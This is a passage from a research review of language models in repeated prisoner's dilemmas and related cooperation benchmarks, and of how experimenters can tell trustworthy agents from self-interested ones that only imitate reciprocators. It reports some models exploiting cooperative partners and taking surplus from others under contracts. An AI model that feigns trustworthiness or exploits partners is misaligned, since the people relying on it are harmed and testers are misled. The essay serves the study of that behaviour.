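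Selection by score has the opposite effect when there is only one round. GPT-4o's occasional cooperation lowers its score, so it dies out, and the average falls from 0.072 to 0.021. Selection favours cooperation only where cooperation raises scores. This is good news for anyone designing a marketplace in which agents deal with each other repeatedly, but less reassuring for someone who will deal with an agent once, because an agent can do well in the repeated games without any tendency to cooperate in a single round.

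### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Repetition supports cooperation only if the same players keep meeting. *CoopEval* tests three arrangements that either don't depend on this or replace the threat of retaliation with something stronger. It proves that each can in principle support full cooperation between self-interested players, although universal defection remains an equilibrium too.

With reputation, each player meets a randomly chosen partner every round and sees what that partner did recently. A player who cheats one partner can therefore lose the cooperation of the next. This is called indirect reciprocity, and ratings keep sellers honest in an online market in roughly the same way. Reputation raised the average score to only 0.321.

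The researchers also tried a version with a wider record, which showed what the partner's former partners had done, what *their* partners had done, and so on. The average fell to 0.227, and Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. In theory the wider record should help, because a record showing only that a player defected last round doesn't show whether they cheated someone or punished a cheat, and a wider one can.

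The models' responses to each other's records help explain the poor results. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so there was little incentive to build a good reputation. Uncertainty about the other player's intentions came up in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other arrangement. Tewolde notes that the models had no way to agree on a shared rule for judging each other's past behaviour, and thinks one might help.

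A mediator is a third party that follows a public plan to choose moves for players who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, because a player who delegates never cooperates while the other defects. The models proposed mediators, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winner. This brought the average to 0.695. GPT-4o and Qwen lowered the average because they often didn't delegate even when it was in their interest.

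Contracts did best, at 0.801. The models again made proposals and voted on them, this time for payments that depended on what each player did. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma pay 2 points to the player they exploited. The defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player now gets more points by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

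Some of the models also did suspiciously well out of contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. The payments only move points between players, so its surplus came from somebody else. Claude was sometimes too generous, and in the public goods game it averaged less than universal defection would have paid, though its results there varied enormously. After simulated selection, both mediation and contracts reached almost exactly 1. (The simulation can't handle reputation, because partners change every round.)

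Tewolde warns that the benchmark tests only one or two versions of each arrangement, so the ranking may not hold for other versions. The benchmark also ranks the arrangements by how well they produce cooperation. A binding contract, for example, leaves an agent little opportunity to betray anyone, so the agent's good conduct under a contract is poor evidence of how it would behave without one.

### Does a longer future bring more cooperation?

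*CoopEval* found no trend in average scores when it varied the probability of another round (δ) in the prisoner's dilemma. The scores were 0.86, 0.77 and 0.84 for δ of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These changes are much smaller than going from a single round to an 80% chance of another, but one might still expect them to have some effect if models were weighing the future carefully. The researchers say the lack of a trend agrees with *Strategies of Cooperation and Defection in Five Large Language Models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), which also found that models' play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did not depend on δ.

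Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered language models in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger. Players knew the chance that each round would be the last, which was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament. Without a cap on length, matches would last an average of ten, four and about 1.3 rounds, respectively. After each of five phases, successful players became more common, much as in *CoopEval*'s simulation, but here the players then played new matches.

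| Share of moves that were cooperative | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 63.1% | 47.3% | not tested |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 80.9% | 80.2% | not tested |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

Both Gemini models cooperated less when further rounds were less likely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating in the tournament where they were least likely. The OpenAI models hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini cooperated most in that tournament, where cooperation made least sense. Its opponents had taken all its places by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts strategically and that OpenAI's models are naively trusting.

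The thresholds for each game explain much of the apparent disagreement with *CoopEval*. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later round of mutual defection (1 instead of 3). Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2. A 10% or 25% chance of ending gives a δ of 0.9 or 0.75, well above this threshold, while a 75% chance gives 0.25, well below it. *CoopEval* tested only values of δ above the threshold for its own game.

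The two studies mostly tested different things. Above the threshold, cooperation need not grow with δ in theory, so an agent that cooperates equally at 0.7 and 0.9 isn't making a mistake. Below it, a self-interested agent should stop cooperating, but only Payne and Alloui-Cros report a result there. Of the two small models it covers, one stopped and the other didn't, and they ran each tournament only once. Google and OpenAI have since replaced all four models in the table, so the contrast is an unreliable guide to how the companies' current models differ.

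GPT-4o mini's apparent rise to 95.7% may be a result of shorter matches rather than a change in strategy. When three quarters of matches end after one round, most moves are opening moves. A player that always opens by cooperating and retaliates when cheated will have a higher cooperation rate in short matches, because it has fewer chances to retaliate. GPT-4o mini could have played by this same rule in all three tournaments. The 95.7% figure also comes from only 194 decisions. Gemini's fall to 2.2% can't be explained this way, because the model must have changed its opening move.

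### Thinking about the future and acting on it

Payne and Alloui-Cros also had the models explain every move. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, both of which had played in the tournaments, to classify about a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. Where the two classifiers agreed, about 95% of Gemini's explanations and 76% of those from OpenAI's models mentioned the length of the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning guided the choices. For example, when the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the cases where it mentioned the length of the game and 81.6% of those where it didn't.

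This is suggestive, but a model that is already inclined to defect may mention the ending because it makes a good excuse. The explanations are also not always well reasoned. Two models noticed the chance of the game ending but don't seem to have calculated anything with it. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini gave that chance as a reason to maximise its points in the short term, even though three more rounds would follow on average, which is plenty of time for a partner to retaliate. GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake. Told that the game had a 75% chance of ending, it decided to cooperate because this "could foster trust" if the game went on.

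### Very long games

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a third experiment, which covers longer games. Six models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma (called a trust game in the paper) at six values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, so the expected length ranged from about 3 rounds to 20. The models were Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max, and at least the first five now have newer versions. Most models scored highest when the expected length was about 13 rounds, and their cooperation was also close to its highest at that length. In longer games, some models did better and others worse.

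This may be compatible with *CoopEval*'s finding that δ makes no difference. Yue and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that reciprocity needs time to become stable. If two players need a few rounds to settle into cooperation, those rounds make up a larger share of a short match than of a long one, so average cooperation will rise with length even if the players ignore δ. All six values of δ were also well above the threshold, which for these payoffs is only 1/3.

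The dip after 13 rounds is harder to explain, and it may be chance. Yue and colleagues print a set of matches between Gemini and DeepSeek at a δ of 0.8, and the results vary widely. In one 12-round match, both models cooperated throughout. In another of the same length, with only the seats swapped, they defected almost throughout. Since both patterns can be equilibria, a small difference in the opening moves can decide which one a pair falls into. An average over a few such matches could easily rise or fall by chance.

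A better test would compare only first moves, which can't depend on how the match has gone or how long it turns out to be. If models cooperate on the first move more often when the chance of another round (δ) is 0.9 than when it is 0.3, they are responding to the prospect of further rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round comes close to this test by accident, because most of its matches had only one move.

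### Comparison with people

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments with people, cooperation declined below the threshold and varied above it. Gemini 2.5 Flash matches the human pattern below the threshold, but GPT-4o mini doesn't. Above the threshold, the models' results also vary and look rather like the human ones.

This comparison is limited because the people in these experiments played many repeated games in a row, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros's models saw only the current match and so started each one without experience. The nearest equivalent to human experience in these studies is selection, which replaces unsuccessful players instead of teaching them. A model's first match therefore doesn't show that it couldn't learn to take δ into account, or that a person in their first match would do much better.

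*CoopEval* found that models cooperated less when they had to rely on a stranger's record than when they kept the same partner. The paper again draws a contrast with people, citing an earlier experiment in which they gave more when reciprocity was indirect. But the people in that experiment were passing on help they had received, which is a different kind of indirect reciprocity from judging someone by their record.

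### A known last round

All these games had a maximum length, but the prompts described only the chance of another round. *CoopEval* ran 15 rounds, Payne and Alloui-Cros stopped matches at 30, and the matches that Yue and colleagues print had a limit of 35. If the models had known these limits, they would have had an argument, by backward induction, for defecting from the start.

These experiments therefore can't show what a model does when it knows that a round is the last. In *CoopEval*'s single-round games, recent models told to maximise their points nearly always defected. An announced last round has the same payoffs, so the same models would probably defect there too. But by then they would have a history with the partner, and a model that has cooperated for nine rounds might continue to do so.

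People usually keep cooperating until shortly before a known end. A model might instead defect from the first round because it has learned the textbook argument for doing so, or cooperate to the end because it isn't tracking the rounds. Cooperation caused by not tracking the rounds would look like loyalty in the results, so the experimenter would need to check that the model could identify which round it was in.

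One could test this by having the same models play two versions of the game, one announced as exactly ten rounds long and one with a δ of 0.9, which also lasts ten rounds on average. The tenth round is the most informative, because a self-interested player still has a future to protect in the uncertain version but not in the announced one. If a model cooperates in the tenth round of both, and understands that the announced game is about to end, the prospect of further rounds can't be what keeps it cooperating.

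## What cooperation in a repeated game reveals about the agent

In a repeated game, every move after the first can be a response to what the partner has done, and these responses can distinguish agents that otherwise look alike. A repeated game also gives an experimenter more moves to interpret, but this is less useful with language models, because the experimenter can run a one-round game a thousand times with a model that remembers none of the earlier runs.

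Suppose one agent always cooperates, another plays tit for tat and a third plays grim trigger. Against a partner who always cooperates, all three cooperate in every round, so even a thousand rounds would not distinguish them. A tester can distinguish them by having the partner defect once, in round five, and then return to cooperating. In round six, only the agent that always cooperates still does so. In round seven, the tit-for-tat agent starts cooperating again, but the grim-trigger agent keeps defecting.

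Real players differ in this way too. *Algorithmic cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which moves bring higher rewards. The algorithms tended to cooperate less than people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, particularly where cooperation was risky or couldn't be an equilibrium. They also often used different strategies, so the two groups behaved differently both during normal play and after a player deviated from it. Comparing only cooperation rates would leave out much of this difference.

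An experimenter can also change one condition of a repeated game, such as whether the agent knows this round is the last, and hold the rest fixed. That is much harder in a single-winner betrayal game, where the alliances and the state of the board change every turn and either might explain a betrayal.

Cooperation in a repeated game is hard to interpret because a self-interested agent also cooperates when it benefits from doing so. It may also retaliate and forgive just as a fair-minded agent would, because a strategy like tit for tat can serve its interests. Announcing the last round may not solve this problem. Backward induction implies that self-interested players will then defect from the start, but by a well-known argument they may still cooperate for most of the match.

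### Why a selfish player imitates a reciprocator

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) wanted to explain why people cooperate in games with a known last round. They showed that two entirely selfish players, A and B, can cooperate if B thinks there is a slight chance that A can only play tit for tat.

Take the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points a round and mutual defection earns 1. Suppose that a hundred rounds remain and that B puts the chance of A being a reciprocator at 10%. B could cooperate until A defects and then defect for good. If A is a reciprocator, B earns 100 points more than from mutual defection. If A is selfish, the worst that can happen is that A defects immediately, which costs B 1 point. On average, B comes out ahead of mutual defection by at least

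0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 points.

B therefore has something to gain from cooperating with a player who is probably selfish.

A tit-for-tat player never defects against a partner who has just cooperated, so if a selfish A defects after B cooperates, B will know that A is selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect until the end. A gains 1 point from the betrayal but loses roughly 1 point in every later round in which B would have cooperated. When many rounds remain, A therefore does better by making exactly the moves a tit-for-tat player would make and delaying the betrayal until few rounds are left.

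Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on B's doubt but not on the length of the match. Both players therefore cooperate in most rounds of a long enough match. In the equilibria that are best for the players, all the defection comes near the end.

However, "near the end" can mean most of the game. With the payoffs and the 10% doubt above, the proof guarantees cooperation only while more than 83 rounds remain, which in a 100-round game means the first 17. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. In one of their examples, B is certain that A plays tit for tat and should defect only in the last round, but the formula still allows defection in the last ten.

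The argument implies that as long as a selfish A imitates a reciprocator perfectly, B learns nothing from A's moves about which type A is. If B's estimate started at 10%, it stays at 10% however many rounds the imitation lasts.

The imitation can continue even when it fools nobody. Suppose B knows that A is selfish, but A isn't sure that B knows. A keeps cooperating in the hope of deceiving B, and B plays along because A's cooperation benefits B too. Two selfish players can therefore build a long record of cooperation even if each knows the other is selfish.

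In another version of the theory, each player suspects that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. This suspicion can also sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but only if both players have it, and even then they may settle into mutual defection instead.

### How far a cooperative move should change the estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of round matters. In a group of 200 agents, 100 are trustworthy and 100 are purely self-interested. An experimenter who picks one at random should initially think it 50% likely to be trustworthy.

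In the middle of a long repeated game, 95 of the trustworthy agents cooperate and so do 90 of the self-interested ones, because cooperating is in their interest. If the experimenter's agent cooperates, it is one of these 185, of which 95 are trustworthy. The estimated probability that it is trustworthy rises only from 50% to 95/185, or about 51%.

Next the experimenter looks at a final round, or one where the partner will never find out what the agent did. Here 90 of the trustworthy agents cooperate, but only 20 of the self-interested ones do. If the agent cooperates, the estimated probability that it is trustworthy rises to 90/110, or 82%.

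In the third test, the agents play a single round and are told to maximise their points. Nearly all of them obey, so only 10 trustworthy agents and 5 self-interested ones cooperate. The other 185 defect, and 90 of them are trustworthy, so seeing an agent defect leaves the estimated chance that it is trustworthy at 90/185, or 49%.

| Invented example | Trustworthy agents cooperate | Self-interested agents cooperate | Estimate if the agent cooperates | Estimate if it defects |
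|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle of a long repeated game** | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| **Final or unobserved round** | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| **Single round, told to maximise points** | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

Defection in the middle of the long game and cooperation in the single round would each change the estimate noticeably, but each occurs in only 15 of the 200 agents. The final round is informative whether the agent cooperates or defects.

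The rounds of a long game aren't independent evidence, because an agent that cooperates in round three because cooperation serves its interests has the same reason to cooperate in round four. If the rounds were independent, twenty cooperative rounds would raise the estimate to about 75%, and a hundred would raise it above 99%. But if the 90 self-interested agents are the ones that have understood the game, they will cooperate in all twenty rounds, as will the 95 trustworthy ones, and the estimate will stay at 51%.

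Even when small differences do add up, they may reflect skill. A self-interested agent that makes fewer mistakes will cooperate more reliably without being more trustworthy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robot opponents. Cognitive ability predicted how close they came to the best strategy, while other personal differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperating. Some participants also cooperated after they had already defected, a strategic error that would be easy to mistake for goodwill.

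The final round can also mislead if the experimenter looks at it alone. An agent that cooperates in it may not have understood that the game is ending. An agent that defects may have been defecting all along, or may be responding to its partner's defection in the previous round. Comparing rounds helps rule out these explanations. Suppose an agent cooperates while more rounds remain, its partner never defects, and the agent then defects in a round it knows is the last. The most likely reason is that no rounds remain after it.

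In an experiment with people, Reuben and Suetens (2012, *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*) compared how the same person behaves when the game will continue and when it won't, taking account of what that person expects from the partner. Somebody who returns cooperation only when the game will continue is cooperating strategically, while somebody who returns it in both cases has another reason. They concluded that the most common motive for cooperation in repeated games is strategic.

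With language models, an experimenter can run a stricter version of the ten-round comparison suggested earlier by copying a match up to round nine and changing only the announcement about the tenth. The two copies then have identical histories, which no experiment can arrange for two people.

### What an order to maximise points does

In many experiments with language models, researchers tell the agent to get as many points as it can. This instruction makes the game well defined, but it gives a trustworthy agent and a self-interested one the same goal, so it removes much of the difference the researchers are looking for.

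In a single round, both then defect, as in the third row of the table. In the middle of a repeated game, both cooperate because cooperating is how they carry out the order, which may be why the models in *CoopEval* so often gave self-interest as their reason. The order weakens the test even more in the final round, which is otherwise the most informative. Without the order, 90% of the trustworthy agents in the example cooperate in that round, but most would probably defect with it, making the round nearly useless.

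A person who gives this order also relies on the agent to carry it out, so defecting may be no more a sign of bad faith than ending an alliance in So Long Sucker.

Leaving out the order also has a drawback, because the experimenter then knows less about what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent may cooperate only because it doesn't care about the points. A sensible compromise is to run the game both with and without the order. An agent that defects in the last round only when it has the order is probably following instructions. If it defects there in both versions, the experimenter has better evidence that its earlier cooperation was strategic.

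### People in matches with a known end

Experiments with people show how hard it is to tell the two kinds of cooperator apart. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested whether players behave as Kreps and colleagues' theory predicts. Each player made 200 choices in one of four groups. One group played twenty ten-round matches, and another played 200 single-round games. The other two groups also played twenty ten-round matches, but with a 50% chance in one group and a 0.1% chance in the other that the partner was a computer playing tit for tat.

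If selfish players cooperate because their partner might be a reciprocator, a real chance of meeting one should make them cooperate more. The *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which reviews this experiment and many later ones, reports that it did. Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50% chance of meeting the computer and lowest in the single-round games. By the end of the session, players in the ten-round matches cooperated more than 60% of the time in the first round and stayed above 50% for at least six rounds, but cooperated less than 10% of the time in the last round.

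More than four fifths of the cooperation in round six had therefore disappeared by round ten. This doesn't mean that four fifths of the cooperators were strategic, because reciprocators can defect in the last round too. A reciprocator will defect in round ten if its partner defected in round nine, and may also defect because it expects its partner to defect in round ten. The average cooperation rate doesn't distinguish either kind of defection from a selfish player's betrayal.

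Andreoni and Miller also found that some people seem to cooperate without any prospect of reward. In the single-round games, where nobody could build a reputation, cooperation persisted through all 200 rounds. They infer that the population includes a significant number of "altruistic types", and that the reputations people build in the longer matches are well deserved. The persistent cooperators were a minority, since Embrey and colleagues put the cooperation rate in the single-round games below 30% over the last ten rounds. Still, if some players are genuine reciprocators, a selfish player can reasonably bet on meeting one.

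Later experiments complicate the theory. Cooper and colleagues (1996) compared single rounds with ten-round matches and concluded that people cooperated both to build reputations and out of altruism, and that neither motive alone explained all the results. Cox and colleagues (2015) showed some players how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment. If cooperation depends on doubt about what kind of player the partner is, removing that doubt should make people cooperate less, but they cooperated more. Imitating a reciprocator is therefore probably not the only way a self-interested player ends up cooperating.

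The most persuasive evidence of trustworthy play in Embrey and colleagues' review comes from a much longer experiment by Mao and colleagues (2017). Over twenty weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 matches of ten rounds each, with random partners. Overall, they learned to defect a little earlier, and then partial cooperation mostly stabilised. About 40% of them cooperated conditionally and never defected first, even though they lost a significant number of points by doing so. They had seen hundreds of matches end, so inexperience is a poor explanation for their cooperation. A few matches per person would not have supported that conclusion, because a participant who cooperates in the last round of their first few matches may not have learned yet that defecting there earns more points.

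### Altruism shows where cooperation doesn't pay

Another approach is to measure people's altruism separately and see whether it predicts how they play. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand did this in *Who cooperates in repeated games* (2014) with 278 people, most of them students in the Boston area. The participants played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance after each round that another would follow. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the group. The computer reversed one move in eight, and the partner couldn't tell whether a defection was deliberate.

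With so many accidental defections, always defecting was the only equilibrium in the group with the smallest benefit, 3 units, while cooperation could be an equilibrium in the other groups. Afterwards, each participant received $6 and could share it with a stranger who would take part later and had no way to respond. In this task, which economists call the dictator game and use to measure altruism, 45 per cent of participants gave something.

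In the group where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, people who gave money also cooperated more over the whole match. In the other groups, giving did not significantly predict cooperation. When cooperation didn't pay, people who gave nothing were more likely than givers to defect in every round, but when it did pay, they were, if anything, slightly less likely to. Most participants also said that earning the most in the long run mattered more to their cooperation than helping their partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone.

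These results fit the idea that profitable cooperation hides people's motives, but they have weaknesses. The group with the smallest benefit had only 72 people, and the link between giving and cooperation there was barely statistically significant. The difference between that group and the others was significant only after Dreber and colleagues adjusted for individual characteristics. In the groups where cooperation could be profitable, people who gave more were also more willing to forgive a partner, so altruism may have had some influence even there. Giving money to a stranger is also different from staying loyal to someone who relies on you.

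If the pattern holds, a high benefit from cooperating hides an agent's motive, and repetition alone does not. All four groups played repeated games with matches averaging about eight rounds, but the benefit of cooperating differed. An experimenter studying an AI agent could therefore keep a repeated game, with its long histories and planted defections, and reduce the benefit of cooperating until a self-interested agent has no reason to cooperate. Shortening the game would also remove the incentive, but it would leave fewer responses to observe.

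Evidence also suggests that a person's willingness to give something up to help others is a lasting trait. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) called it the "cooperative phenotype", meaning a fairly stable, observable characteristic. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017) tested the idea with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that cooperative behaviour was stable across settings and over time.

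The trait is a willingness to bear a cost, and someone who cooperates because it is profitable doesn't bear one over the match as a whole. A stable trait can therefore predict costly cooperation in many settings and still fail to predict profitable cooperation, which is consistent with Dreber and colleagues' finding that generosity in one game is often a poor predictor of cooperation in another. Researchers established that the trait is stable in people by testing the same individuals repeatedly, and those results give no reason to assume that it is stable in a language model.

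### When people play against programs

Repeated games sometimes reveal a difference that single rounds miss. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play prisoner's dilemmas either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. Participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person in single-round games, but less likely to cooperate with the agent in games with a fixed number of repeated rounds.

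Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also recorded what participants expected their partners to do, which gives some evidence about why participants defected. A player who defects while expecting the partner to defect may only be protecting themselves, but one who expects the partner to cooperate is exploiting them. Participants were more likely to exploit artificial agents than other people, even though a person stood behind the agent.

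Researchers could ask an AI agent for the same kind of prediction before each move. Its answers would help to distinguish cautious defection from exploitative defection, and would show whether an agent that defects in the last round expected its partner to defect too. Asking might change the agent's behaviour by making it think about its partner, so researchers should leave the question out of some matches and compare the results.

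The experiment also suggests a reason to be careful when interpreting an AI agent's record against human partners. If people exploit programs more readily than they exploit each other, an agent that plays tit for tat will retaliate more often, and so cooperate less, than it would if people treated it like a person. Giving every agent a partner that follows the same fixed strategy would avoid this, since any difference in the agents' records would then come from the agents or from chance.

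## How agents answer cooperation, defection and mistakes

When every agent plays the same scripted partner, an experimenter can compare how the agents respond to the partner's moves. A round has four possible outcomes: both players cooperate, only the partner defects, only the agent defects, or both defect. The table gives the chance that each of five strategies cooperates in the next round after each outcome.

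| Chance of cooperating next | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Tit for tat** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Generous tit for tat** | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| **Grim trigger** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Generous tit for tat copies the partner's last move, except that it cooperates after one defection in ten. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches.

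An agent retaliates if it stops cooperating after a round in which only its partner defected. Its move after a round in which only it defected is harder to interpret, because two different strategies would both defect again. Grim trigger does so because its partner defected earlier, while win-stay, lose-shift does so because its last defection scored well. Against a partner who always cooperates, grim trigger never defects, but win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting for the rest of the match if it defects once by accident. Researchers therefore also need to record who defected first and whether the agent exploits a partner who never retaliates.

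Researchers define forgiveness differently. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, call an agent forgiving if it cooperates again once a partner who defected has returned to cooperating. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, call it forgiving if it cooperates in the round immediately after the defection, without waiting for the partner to cooperate again. Tit for tat therefore always forgives under the first definition and never under the second.

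### What one mistake can do

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in round 3. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **A, if B forgives** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | C | C | C |
| **B, forgiving in round 4** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

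In round 4, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and they begin taking turns punishing each other. If A makes a second mistake by defecting in round 6, when B is already defecting, each then copies the other's defection and both defect from then on.

If B ignores the mistake and cooperates in round 4, cooperation returns at once. With the payoffs used earlier, B earns 2 points instead of 3 in round 4, but 2 instead of 0 in round 5, so forgiving earns B 4 points over the two rounds instead of 3.

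B can't know that the defection was a mistake, and a player who forgives every defection can be exploited, so generous tit for tat forgives only some of them. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments included a version that forgives 10% of defections. When two players using this version are retaliating in turn, exactly one is due to retaliate in each round, so they need ten rounds on average to restore cooperation. If they forgave a third of defections, they would need three rounds on average.

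If a player forgives too often, its partner can score more by always defecting than by cooperating. If B forgives a share *g* of defections and A defects in every round, A earns 3 points when B forgives and 1 when B retaliates, an average of 1 + 2*g* a round. Steady cooperation would earn A 2 points a round, so A does better by always defecting if B forgives more than half of all defections.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster. After A's mistake, A repeats the defection because it scored well, and B switches to defecting because cooperating scored badly. Both then get only 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation. Grim trigger never recovers. If each player has a 1% chance of making a mistake each round, two grim-trigger players cooperate for only about 50 rounds on average before a mistake ends their cooperation.

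### Three patterns in one early experiment

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (posted in 2023, published in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models knew the number of rounds. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. Some partners followed simple scripts, including one that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

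| Share of rounds in which the model defected | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects only in round 1 | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **text-davinci-002** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| **Claude 2** | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| **text-davinci-003** | 90% | 10% | 40% |

These models are now several generations old, but three patterns in the results recur in later work. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 (an OpenAI model from 2022) never retaliated, GPT-4 never forgave, and Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 exploited a partner without provocation.

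### Agents that don't forgive

When a partner defected in the first round and then cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine. It cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, and also with a copy of itself, even though it could have gained by defecting in the last round. Its play against the scripted partners is exactly what grim trigger would produce. Akata and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was unforgiving and selfish, and that it mostly defected in these games. Their results don't quite support the second claim.

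GPT-4 still held the grudge when the researchers changed the wording, the labels for the moves, the cover story and the length of the game. But it started cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Akata and colleagues took the idea for this change from an experiment in which people also forgave more after hearing that their partners could err. So GPT-4 could forgive, but by default it seems to have treated an unexplained defection as deliberate.

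Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play longer matches, of 100 rounds, against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They repeated each match 100 times. Before relying on the results, they checked that the models could answer questions about the rules, the past moves and the score.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners that cooperated less than 40% of the time, and switched to mostly cooperating when the partner's rate rose above roughly 65%. GPT-3.5 responded more gradually. Llama 3 nearly always cooperated with a partner that never defected, but cooperated less than 30% of the time with any other partner. None of the models was often the first to defect, but none of them, in any condition, combined being nice, forgiving and retaliatory, which is what made tit for tat successful.

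Holding a grudge explains Llama 3's play at least as well as the "exploitative" label that Fontana and colleagues give it. If a partner defects at random in one round out of ten, its first defection comes in round 10 on average. A grim-trigger player would then defect for the remaining 90 rounds, so it would cooperate in about 10% of rounds overall. The researchers' own statistical comparison with known strategies also matched Llama 3 to grim trigger. Llama 3 also cooperated with the partner that never defected, which would have been an exploitative model's best opportunity.

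Random partners are also a poor test of forgiveness. Their moves don't depend on what the model does, so neither forgiving nor retaliating can make them cooperate more. The model was prompted to earn as many points as possible in the long run, and constant defection earns the most against such a partner.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites both of these studies for the view that language models, like people, find it hard to restore trust after a betrayal, but this does not hold for all later models. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was the most forgiving in a tournament with Google's and OpenAI's models. It was willing to cooperate again both after its partner had exploited it and after successfully defecting itself.

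Affonso (2026) tested 25 more recent models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In one example, it is round 7 of 10, and the partner has defected twice in a row after four rounds of mutual cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated anyway, because mutual cooperation would benefit both players in the long run. GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation, defected and gave the partner's repeated defections as its reason. But it would almost certainly have defected whatever the partner had done, since it cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first.

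An unforgiving agent can still be trustworthy. If it behaves like grim trigger, it never defects against a partner who has always cooperated. But people and programs that deal with an agent will sometimes pay late or misread a message, and an agent that can't tell such mistakes from deliberate defection will stop cooperating with partners who meant well.

### Trust after a teammate's mistakes

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied mistakes directly, using an escape game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Four agents need a four-part password to leave a room, and each knows only one part. An agent can pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it itself, or it can rely on the teammate's answer. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the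 fourth followed a script that set when its answers were right or wrong.

Chen compared how often a model checked its teammates' answers with and without memory of earlier games, and used the drop in checks as the measure of trust. With a teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked far less. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7.

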